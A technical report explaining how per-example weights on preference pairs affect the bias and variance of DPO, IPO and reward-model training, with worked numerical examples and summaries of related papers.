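# How weighting preference examples affects offline and on-policy preference optimization

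## Preference pairs, reward models and where a weight can enter

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers show people, or another model, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, then adjust the language model to make responses of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe, in which developers train a model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard example of methods that skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

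By default, every comparison counts equally in training. But some comparisons involve text that the model would hardly ever write, and some have doubtful labels, so a developer may want to give each one a per-example weight, a number that multiplies its contribution. The effect of the weight depends on where in the pipeline it is applied.

### Pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The policy π_θ is the language model with parameters θ, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that it writes y in reply to x.

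A label gives the order of two responses but not the distance between them. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies a scale. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Because the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The assumption is quite restrictive. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if their actual rate is different.

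A reward model r_φ estimates the hidden reward. It is usually a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the internal state at the last token into a single number. Training minimizes

L_R(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻))],

where E is the average over the preference pairs. The quantity inside σ is the margin, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. According to Lambert, developers most often make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

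The policy should then earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

with responses y sampled from π_θ itself. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two models agree, and β > 0 sets how much a departure costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It holds the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

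### The DPO and IPO losses

DPO starts from the fact that this objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, define

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π_opt / π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put this into the objective for one prompt, and it becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy and the second is largest, at zero, when π_θ equals π_opt. So π_opt is the best policy.

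Nobody can compute Z(x), which runs over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of rewards between two responses to one prompt, and there β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is β times

h_θ = log(π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)),

and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the policy:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β h_θ)].

The term β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of a response, and β h_θ is the margin under that reward. The margin can grow even when both responses become less probable, as long as the log-probability of the rejected response falls more.

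The gradient of the DPO loss already contains a weight. For one pair it is

−β σ(−β h_θ) (∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x)).

The factor σ(−β h_θ) is 0.88 for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a margin of 2, and 0.12 for one that it ranks correctly by the same margin. At the start of training, when π_θ equals π_ref, it is one half for every pair. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without the factor could make the language model degenerate. Any weight w applied to a pair's loss multiplies this factor.

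Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a weakness in the logistic form. If one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal DPO policy then gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of β. Small samples create such certainty by accident. When raters prefer a response 80% of the time, three labels out of three will agree in its favor about half the time. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

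L_IPO(θ) = E[(h_θ − 1/(2β))²].

IPO sets a finite target for the log-ratio gap h_θ. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and one response always preferred, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 0.1, so β still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO keeps pushing every pair further apart, though more weakly as the gap grows, while IPO pulls a pair back once h_θ exceeds the target. Both losses depend on the policy only through h_θ, and Tang (2024) plots them, suitably scaled, as functions of h_θ.

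Notation varies between papers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for the KL strength, and many authors write y_w for the winning response. This report uses θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's parameters, β for the KL strength, and w only for weights.

### Fresh responses and old ones

On-policy learning with a learned reward repeats the same steps. The current policy writes new responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty. The code then subtracts a baseline, such as the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The result is the advantage A(x, y), which estimates how much better the response is than what the policy usually produces. If four responses to a prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4. The optimizer then moves the parameters along the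 policy gradient, the average of A(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x), which makes responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Subtracting a baseline can remove much of the noise from the gradient estimate. It does not change the expected gradient if the baseline does not depend on the response being scored, because ∇log π_θ(y | x) averages to zero over the policy's own responses.

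Papers often use offline and off-policy interchangeably, but offline refers to how the data is collected and off-policy to which model wrote the responses. In the offline setting of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), the learner receives a fixed log that the fitted model has no influence on; in the online setting, the policy fitted to the earlier observations collects the next one. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call training on-policy when the model being optimized generates the responses, and off-policy when other models generated them. Their off-policy experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset of 63,000 pairs with responses from models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2.

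Pairs sampled from an earlier version of the policy are off-policy, just as pairs from a different model are. Suppose a developer samples pairs from π_ref, has them labelled and runs DPO from π_ref. The pairs are on-policy at the first gradient step, but they become off-policy once the policy changes, though only slightly at first. RLHF has a less visible form of the same problem. The responses in the policy update may be fresh, but the reward model that scores them was trained on pairs sampled from the starting policy.

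### Bias and variance

Training on unlimited preference pairs from one source would settle on one fixed model, and that model's error is the bias. Real datasets are finite, so a second dataset of the same size from the same source would give a somewhat different model. The variance is how much such models differ from one another.

This is how learning theory uses the terms. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) equates bias with approximation error, which comes from choosing too small a class of functions, and variance with estimation error, which comes from the limited sample. In classical statistics, bias has the narrower meaning of the gap between the average estimate at a given sample size and the truth, so even an estimator that converges on the truth can be biased, as *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) notes. *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali,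 2024) shows that the two vocabularies are connected but not equivalent. The learning-theory meaning is the useful one for weights because it separates errors that more labelling would fix from those that would remain even with unlimited data.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the separation explicit for DPO. Its bound on how far a trained model's logistic loss can exceed the lowest possible value is a sum of several parts. One part shrinks as the network grows, and another measures how badly the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. The rest is estimation error, which has one term for the complexity of the network class and a second that falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so halving that second term takes four times the data.

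Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero for any three responses, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, 1 and −1. They sum to 1, so no assignment of rewards reproduces these preferences, even though they contain no cycle. Wills and colleagues square this sum and average it over triples of responses. They prove that if the average is nonzero, the loss has a lower bound that no larger network can remove, provided that the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and the scores are bounded.

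Two further sources of bias matter for weighting. The first is that the derivation of DPO assumes the policy can represent π_opt, which a network with finitely many parameters generally cannot do, as *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out. The second is using a model on different text from what it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model whose family does not contain the true human reward. Even with unlimited pairs from the starting policy, training finds the best approximation for that policy's responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

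### Three places for a weight

A dataset without explicit weights still weights each comparison by how often it occurs. Gopalan and colleagues write the DPO loss as a sum over distinct comparisons, each multiplied by its number of occurrences. A pair that appears three times acts like a single pair with w = 3, and leaving a pair out is the same as setting w = 0. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which parameters minimize the loss, so doubling every weight changes the length of a plain gradient step but not those parameters.

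In an offline loss, the weight multiplies the term of one pair:

L(θ) = −E[w(x, y⁺, y⁻) log σ(β h_θ)].

The same w can also multiply the squared term in IPO. Zhou and colleagues compute w from the length-adjusted probabilities of the two responses under the current policy, so pairs the policy is more likely to generate count for more. Because this w depends on θ, they treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the optimizer could reduce the loss on a difficult pair by making both responses improbable, which would shrink the weight without correcting the ranking. In DPO, w multiplies the factor already in the gradient, so a pair with a smaller w can still have a larger total factor. For example, a pair with w = 0.5 and a margin of −2 gets a total factor of 0.44, while a pair with w = 1 and a margin of +2 gets 0.12.

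In the reward-model loss, the formula looks almost the same:

L(φ) = −E[w(x, y⁺, y⁻) log σ(r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻))].

Ackermann and colleagues set w to an importance weight, the probability of both responses under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting policy. The prompt's frequency and the raters' chance of choosing y⁺ are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The weight does not contain φ, so it needs no stop-gradient. It changes the reward model, including its scores for responses that appear in no pair, and affects the policy only when the policy next trains on those scores. The weight also becomes outdated as the policy changes. Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it once every k updates.

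In the policy update, the weight multiplies a single sampled response:

g = E[w(x, y) A(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)].

Here there is no chosen or rejected response and no human label. The sign of the advantage determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and a positive w changes only the size of the update. Usually, w is the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio is 1 when the response has just been sampled and moves away from 1 as the optimizer takes several steps on the same batch, which is why Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm, limits its effect.

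## Whether a weight changes the answer or only the noise

Weighting a preference pair affects bias if it changes the model that training would converge to with unlimited data. Otherwise, it affects only variance. Which of these happens depends mostly on whether the model family can reproduce the preferences in the data.

The distinction comes from work on covariate shift, where the training inputs are distributed differently from the inputs of interest but the relation between input and label is the same. If a straight line is fitted to the curve y = x², the best slope is 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. Someone with data from both ranges who cares only about the second should give the first little weight. But if the model is a parabola, both ranges give the same curve, so the weights don't change the answer.

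Shimodaira (2000) proved a general version of this for large samples in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. If the model is misspecified, the best weight is the importance weight, which is the probability of an input under the distribution of interest divided by its probability in the data. If the model family contains the true distribution, the best weight is the same for every example. For moderate samples, the best weight is between these two, and Shimodaira chooses it by minimizing an estimate of the expected loss.

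For preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is which of them won.

### When every weighting has the same optimum

Let p be the true probability that one response beats the other, and q the model's probability. Averaged over the labels, the logistic loss on that pair is a constant plus KL(p ‖ q), the KL divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities, which is zero only when q equals p. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the whole Bradley–Terry loss is, up to constants, the average of these divergences, with each pair counting as often as it occurs in the data. If f is that frequency and w is a weight that ignores the label, the weighted loss is

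L_w = constant + Σ w f KL(p ‖ q),

with the sum running over all pairs. If some member of the model family makes every term zero, it minimizes the sum for any positive weights. If no member does, lowering one term means raising another, and the weights set the rate of exchange.

The weights must be positive on enough pairs to connect all the responses through comparisons. If a developer sets w = 0 on every pair that compares a short answer with a long one, the rewards of all the long answers could rise by 5 without changing the loss. The data would then no longer determine whether short or long answers are better.

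The weights must also not depend on which response won. Suppose response A beats response B 73% of the time and a developer doubles the weight whenever A wins. The weighted odds rise from 2.7 to 5.4 and the fitted margin from 1 to 1.69, regardless of model size. The weight that Zhou and colleagues use for offline pairs meets the condition because it treats the two responses symmetrically. The importance weight that Ackermann and colleagues use for reward models also meets it. A weight that grows when the policy ranks the rejected response above the chosen one does not.

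### What an unnecessary weight costs

When the optimum is the same for every weighting, the only thing left to compare is the variance. Let ℓ be the loss on one pair. With n pairs, and n large, the covariance of the weighted estimate is approximately

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ / n, where H = E[w ∇²ℓ] and G = E[w² ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ].

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. H measures how sharply the weighted loss curves around its minimum, and G measures how much the gradient varies from pair to pair. H is linear in the weights and G is quadratic, so uneven weights add noise faster than they add curvature.

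If the family contains the truth, the expected squared gradient of a pair equals its expected curvature. This common value is the pair's Fisher information I, which measures how much one label narrows down the parameters. With a single parameter the formula becomes

variance = E[w² I] / (n (E[w I])²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this variance is at least 1 / (n E[I]), the variance of the unweighted fit, and the two are equal only if all informative pairs have the same weight.

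Suppose every pair is equally informative, and a developer gives half of them a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of 0.5. The mean weight is 1.25 and the mean squared weight is 2.125, so the variance rises by a factor of 2.125 / 1.25² = 1.36. The developer would need 36% more pairs to offset the increase. Weights of 1 and 0 would double the variance, because they discard half the data.

The unweighted fit is hard to improve on because the logistic loss already weights each pair correctly. Each pair gives a noisy estimate of the parameter, and the best way to combine independent estimates is to weight each by its precision. If two responses differ by d in the one feature that matters, a label on them carries information d² p(1 − p). That is 0.25d² when raters split evenly and 0.105d² when they agree 88% of the time. The curvature of the loss has these same values, so any further weighting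 makes the combined estimate less precise.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extend the result beyond weighted fits in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They prove that when the family contains the truth, no method can improve on the unweighted fit's worst-case error on the distribution of interest by more than a constant factor. One of their examples is logistic regression, which is equivalent to a reward model with only its last layer trainable. With d parameters and a shift of length r between the two distributions, the error is proportional to (d + r²) / n. The shift therefore increases the error, but reweighting doesn't fix this, because pairs far from the distribution of interest still carry information about the same parameters, and a weight that favors nearby pairs wastes it.

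Ge and colleagues show that if the model family doesn't contain the true model, the importance-weighted fit is the best possible in certain constructed cases, provided the weights have an upper bound. They also suggest that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. However, their theorems assume a loss with a single minimum, which fine-tuning a language model doesn't guarantee. For DPO, there are also specific reasons to doubt that the model family is large enough to contain the true model.

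### A policy that cannot express the true rewards

DPO also fits a reward, but it can only choose among the implicit rewards of policies in its model family. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO projects the true reward onto this set by selecting the reward that minimizes the sum of KL divergences over pairs, each multiplied by the pair's count. The counts therefore determine which reward DPO selects, unless the true reward is in the set, in which case they don't matter.

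Gopalan and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. There is one prompt with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best and response 3 the worst. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data is unlimited. The policy has a single parameter,

π_θ ∝ (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1),

and the reference policy is θ = 0, which gives each response a probability of one third. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. No value of θ makes both of them more likely than response 3, although both are better.

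Let t = βθ. The implicit margin is 2t for response 1 over response 2, t for response 1 over response 3, and −t for response 2 over response 3. The true margins are −1, 1 and 2. The implicit margin equals the true one at t = −0.5 for the pair (1,2), t = 1 for (1,3), and t = −2 for (2,3). Depending on the weights, DPO's solution for t can therefore be anywhere between −2 and 1.

The slope of the weighted loss at t = 0 gives the direction in which DPO leaves the reference policy:

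2w₁₂(½ − σ(−1)) + w₁₃(½ − σ(1)) − w₂₃(½ − σ(2)) ≈ 0.462w₁₂ − 0.231w₁₃ + 0.381w₂₃.

The loss is convex in t, so the optimal t is positive exactly when this slope is negative. If w₁₂ and w₂₃ are both 1, the slope is negative when w₁₃ exceeds 0.843 / 0.231, or about 3.65. Above that value, DPO makes the second-best response the most likely one and lowers the best response's probability below where it started.

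In two-stage training, by contrast, an unrestricted reward model has a separate number for each response, so it can match all three preference probabilities. It therefore recovers the rewards 1, 2 and 0, up to a shared constant, under any positive weights. At θ = 0 the slope of the policy step's objective is −1/3, which moves the policy toward response 2. For every θ above 0, the average reward is below its starting value of 1 and there is also a KL penalty, so the policy can't end up on the wrong side of 0. The results for β = 1 are as follows.

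| Training | Weights on (1,2), (1,3), (2,3) | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 1, 1, 1 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO | 10, 1, 1 | −0.49 | 0.19, 0.50, 0.31 | 1.19 |
| DPO | 1, 10, 1 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Reward model, then policy step | any positive weights | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |

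In the fourth row, the data is unlimited and the reference policy covers every response equally, so small samples and missing responses can't explain the failure. The policy in the last row has the same single parameter, θ, but the policy step chooses it by the average reward of the policy's own responses, not by how often each pair occurs. This protects the policy from the weights only if the reward model can express the true rewards. Otherwise, the weights change the reward model's answer too.

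Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a free correction to the implicit reward of each response in the data and penalizes corrections that would change the solution of the policy step. In the three-response example, the permitted corrections raise responses 1 and 2 by the same amount c relative to response 3. The margins become 2t, t + c and −t + c. With t = −0.5 and c = 1.5, they match the true margins exactly, so the weights again do not change the answer. Two-stage training also gives t = −0.5 when β is large, the case for which Gopalan and colleagues derived AuxDPO.

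AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve tested combinations of model, benchmark and training setting. For example, after training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO. Before training, it answered 25.4% correctly. These comparisons support the diagnosis only indirectly, because they don't change the pair weights and because the corrections add two free parameters for every pair, which might help for other reasons.

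### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

The three-response example assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, even a larger network can't remove the dependence on weights.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this situation for IPO, with a policy that can represent any distribution over the responses to one prompt. Each pair consists of two independent draws from a sampling distribution μ, and P_ij is the probability that response i beats response j. They write β for the inverse of the KL strength. With β as the KL strength itself, the IPO solution is

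π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) exp((Pμ)_i / β), where (Pμ)_i = Σ_j P_ij μ_j.

The quantity (Pμ)_i is the win rate of response i against responses drawn from μ, so the answer depends directly on the sampling distribution. The formula also applies when the weight of a pair is a product of one factor per response, v_i v_j, because this weighting has the same effect as sampling from a distribution proportional to μ_i v_i.

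For IPO, μ matters even when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The expected IPO loss on one pair is lowest when the log-ratio gap equals (P_ij − ½) / β. All pairs can reach their targets only if the preference probabilities' margins above ½ add up along a chain. With two 73% preferences in a row, the first response would have to beat the last 96% of the time, but the Bradley–Terry model implies 88%. IPO is therefore misspecified for Bradley–Terry preferences. The earlier argument for equal weights also doesn't apply to IPO, because its squared loss is not the likelihood of the labels.

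In this case the weighting distorts the size of the gaps between responses but not their order. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 again, a uniform reference policy, an unrestricted IPO policy and β = 0.1, response 2 ends up 7.7 times as likely as response 1 under uniform sampling. The factor falls to 5.3 if 80% of the sampled responses are copies of response 3 and the other two make up 10% each, and it rises to 9.3 if 80% are copies of response 2.

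Chen and colleagues prove that IPO keeps the right order under every sampling distribution μ if preferences are strongly transitive. This means the responses can be ranked so that, among any three, the highest beats the lowest at least as reliably as it beats the middle one, and at least as reliably as the middle one beats the lowest. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property for any rewards. If the reference policy isn't uniform, the result applies to how much each response gains relative to the reference. They also show that sampling higher-ranked responses more often widens the gap between two responses, under a condition that the best pairs tend to satisfy when most of the other candidates are clearly bad. Such sampling separates good responses better, but the resulting policy is less varied. The effect can build up if each new policy supplies the pairs for the next round of training.

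IPO doesn't always preserve weaker kinds of order. Suppose response 1 beats both of the others, but only 52% of the time, while response 2 beats response 3 98% of the time. Any majority vote would put response 1 first. But response 1 wins about 52% of the time against a sample made up mostly of response 3, while response 2 wins about 98%, so IPO puts response 2 first. IPO puts response 1 first only if response 3 makes up less than about 4% of the sample.

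Chen and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any fixed μ, there are preferences under which a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head vote does not rank first. For some preferences over K responses with a clear order from best to worst, the choice of μ can put the best response anywhere from first to second-to-last. For other preferences with a clear order, no μ produces the full order.

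A developer who knows the preferences can always choose a μ that puts the head-to-head winner first, by sampling almost nothing but the winner. The winner then has a win rate of about one half, and every other response has a lower one. In practice the developer is trying to learn the preferences, so this is more a reason to include plenty of good responses in the sample than a procedure to follow.

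DPO with an unrestricted policy has the same weakness in a milder form. Chen and colleagues prove that its optimum is independent of μ if and only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Otherwise, the optimum is the policy whose predicted win rates against μ equal the actual ones. Because a response's predicted win rate rises with its implicit reward, DPO ranks responses by their win rate against μ. IPO does the same, so both methods put response 2 first in the same cases. An unrestricted reward model minimizes the same loss as DPO and gives the same ranking. Training a separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent errors caused by inconsistent preferences, although it does prevent those caused by a limited policy.

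It is hard to say how often real preferences are this inconsistent. Chen and colleagues built preference tables for groups of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. After filtering, they had 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 that were not transitive, which suggests that such inconsistency is rare. However, the probabilities in the tables don't come from asking many people to compare the same two responses. They come from a formula applied to the difference between the two responses' ratings on a quality, such as helpfulness, chosen at random for each pair.

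### Weights meant to change the target

Preference data can be inconsistent because annotators disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyzes data in which the choice depends on something the model can't see, such as who the annotator was. It shows that Bradley–Terry training then ranks alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to ranking by average win rate against the other alternatives. The mix of annotators determines those win rates, so a developer who thinks the mix is wrong may want to use weights to change the ranking.

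Suppose 80% of the labels come from a group that prefers response A to response B 73% of the time, and 20% come from a group that prefers A only 12% of the time. In the pooled labels, A wins 61% of the time and its fitted margin is +0.44. If the developer gives the first group's labels a weight of 0.625 and the second group's a weight of 2.5, both groups count equally. A then wins 43% of the weighted comparisons, and the margin becomes −0.30. A larger model would learn the same reversed preference. Because the groups disagree, the weight is correlated with the label, so the rule that weights leave a well-specified optimum unchanged doesn't apply. The weights also make the estimated margin noisier, raising its variance by about 35%.

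Some evidence suggests that small groups do worse under equal weighting. *MixDPO* (2026) reports margins by annotators' level of education for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. Under-represented education groups tended to have lower margins than both the average over comparisons and the average over groups. This is a correlation, and the groups may also differ in how predictable their choices are.

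Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested a correction based on the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. Their Hard Panel trains on a demographically representative panel of raters, and their Soft Panel uses weights instead. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared the models' behavior with a 75-clause constitution drawn up from the views of a representative US panel. The Hard Panel ranked first under all six ways of aggregating the results, and the Soft Panel beat the unweighted baseline. The differences grew with model size, so the weights still mattered in larger models. Sana and colleagues also prove that the Soft Panel recovers the Hard Panel's expected objective, so the Hard Panel's lead must come from something other than that objective.

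Group weights can also depend on each group's loss instead of its population share. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off. The algorithm keeps a weight α_g for each group g. At each step it draws a preference pair, multiplies the weight of that pair's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the policy with the gradient multiplied by α_g. A correction for group size keeps small groups from losing influence because their pairs are drawn less often. The algorithm works with both the DPO and IPO losses.

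Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size. In simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs, their method had the lower worst-group loss. The gap was smaller when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weights had no effect because they were all equal.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The chosen response was the most popular answer in each country, and the rejected response was a random other answer. Over five runs, the adaptive weights improved the worst-off country's loss and accuracy compared with ordinary IPO. The method shifted weight to the second and fifth groups, where the model was already least accurate before preference training. If the numbering follows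 the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weighting by inverse group size would have given its pairs the least weight.

The prompt names the group here, so a sufficiently flexible policy could give each country its own answer. With unlimited data, it would reach the same optimum under any positive group weights, and the adaptive weights would affect only how quickly and precisely it got there. The weights have a lasting effect on the answer because the policy's capacity is limited, so fitting one country better can mean fitting another worse. Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage from adaptive weighting when groups are balanced and about equally difficult. They also warn that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance. They offer a parameter for balancing the two but leave open how to set it.

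## Weights in networks that can fit every pair

The results on well-specified models assume unlimited data. A real dataset is finite and often has only one label for each pair, so a large network may be able to fit every label, including the noisy ones. Fitting one pair then doesn't require fitting another less well, so the weights again don't change the final fit. They still affect how fast training fits each pair, which can matter a good deal in a short run.

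### A squared loss has a target to reach

IPO pulls the log-ratio gap h of every pair toward 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. If a policy has a single parameter θ and two pairs have gaps h₁ = θ and h₂ = 2θ, the gaps can't both be 5. With equal weights the loss is lowest at θ = 3, and with weights of 10 and 1 it is lowest at θ = 4.29. With a second parameter that acts only on the second pair, the gaps become h₁ = θ₁ and h₂ = 2θ₁ + θ₂. Both gaps then equal 5 at θ₁ = 5 and θ₂ = −5, where the loss is zero for any positive weights.

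The same thing happens with more pairs. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from the normalizing term, Ramesh and colleagues show that IPO is a linear regression. Adding weights to their solution gives

θ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀW1 / (2β),

where each row of X is the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected response, W has the weights on its diagonal, and 1 is a column of ones. If there are as many parameters as pairs and X is invertible, W cancels and θ = X⁻¹1 / (2β). With fewer parameters than pairs, W generally stays in the formula.

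A language model usually has far more parameters than there are pairs, so many different policies reach zero loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the gap between two responses but not the probability of either one, which leaves the optimal policy undetermined. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that the weights don't affect which zero-loss solution training finds if the model is linear and the examples are linearly independent. Each gradient step is a weighted sum of the examples' gradients, so the parameters can only move within the space that those gradients span. Exactly one point in that space fits every example, and the weights change only the path training takes to it.

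Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, importance weighting and a method that keeps raising the weight of the worst-performing group all ended at the same parameters. Their proof covers weights that change during training, as long as the training loss still goes to zero. They also extend the result to very wide neural networks. The adaptive group weights that Ramesh and colleagues used with IPO would therefore lose their effect on such a model if it reached IPO's target on every pair.

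Weighting also can't correct every error that remains after a perfect fit. IPO's target is relative to the reference policy, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a pair can have zero loss and still be in the wrong order. Suppose the reference policy favors the rejected response by a log-ratio of 8. With β = 0.1, IPO reduces this by 5, to 3, so the rejected response is still about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. Multiplying the pair's loss by 100 changes nothing, because the loss is already zero.

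### A logistic loss keeps pushing

DPO has no such target. If each pair has one label and the policy can rank every pair correctly, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the margins keep growing as long as training continues.

Suppose the margins m₁ and m₂ of two pairs have perpendicular gradients of length 1, so that a step on one pair leaves the other alone. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each margin grows at the rate w σ(−m). Starting from zero, it satisfies

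m + e^m = 1 + wt,

where t is training time. For large t, m is close to log t + log w. A weight of 10 therefore gives a pair a lead of log 10 ≈ 2.3, which stays the same size while both margins keep growing. The table compares this with IPO at β = 0.1 under the same assumptions. The time units are arbitrary and differ between the two losses.

| Training time | IPO gap, w = 10 | IPO gap, w = 1 | DPO margin, w = 10 | DPO margin, w = 1 |
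|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.32 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.32 | 2.18 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.90 | 4.57 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 11.51 | 9.21 |

In the DPO columns, the ratio of the two margins falls from about 9 to 1.25 and would eventually reach 1. The parameters then point in the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given distance from the starting point. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on linear logistic regression always converges to this direction when the data is separable, meaning that some parameters classify every example correctly. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights don't affect this direction because weighting an example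 is like adding copies of it, and copies don't change which direction has the largest margin.

This theory applies to DPO if the policy stays close enough to its starting point for each margin to be roughly linear in the parameters. Sasaki and Sato (2026) show in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO then becomes a logistic regression whose input for each pair is β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. They caution that the linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model.

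The convergence is extremely slow. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) bounds the distance from the max-margin direction by a constant divided by log t, and the weights affect only the constant. If the example also includes an unseen pair with a margin of 1.2m₂ − m₁, that margin is positive from the start without weights. With a weight of 10 on the first pair, it stays negative until t is about 100,000, even though both training pairs are in the right order throughout. So a weight that makes no difference in the limit can still determine how new responses are ranked for any realistic length of training.

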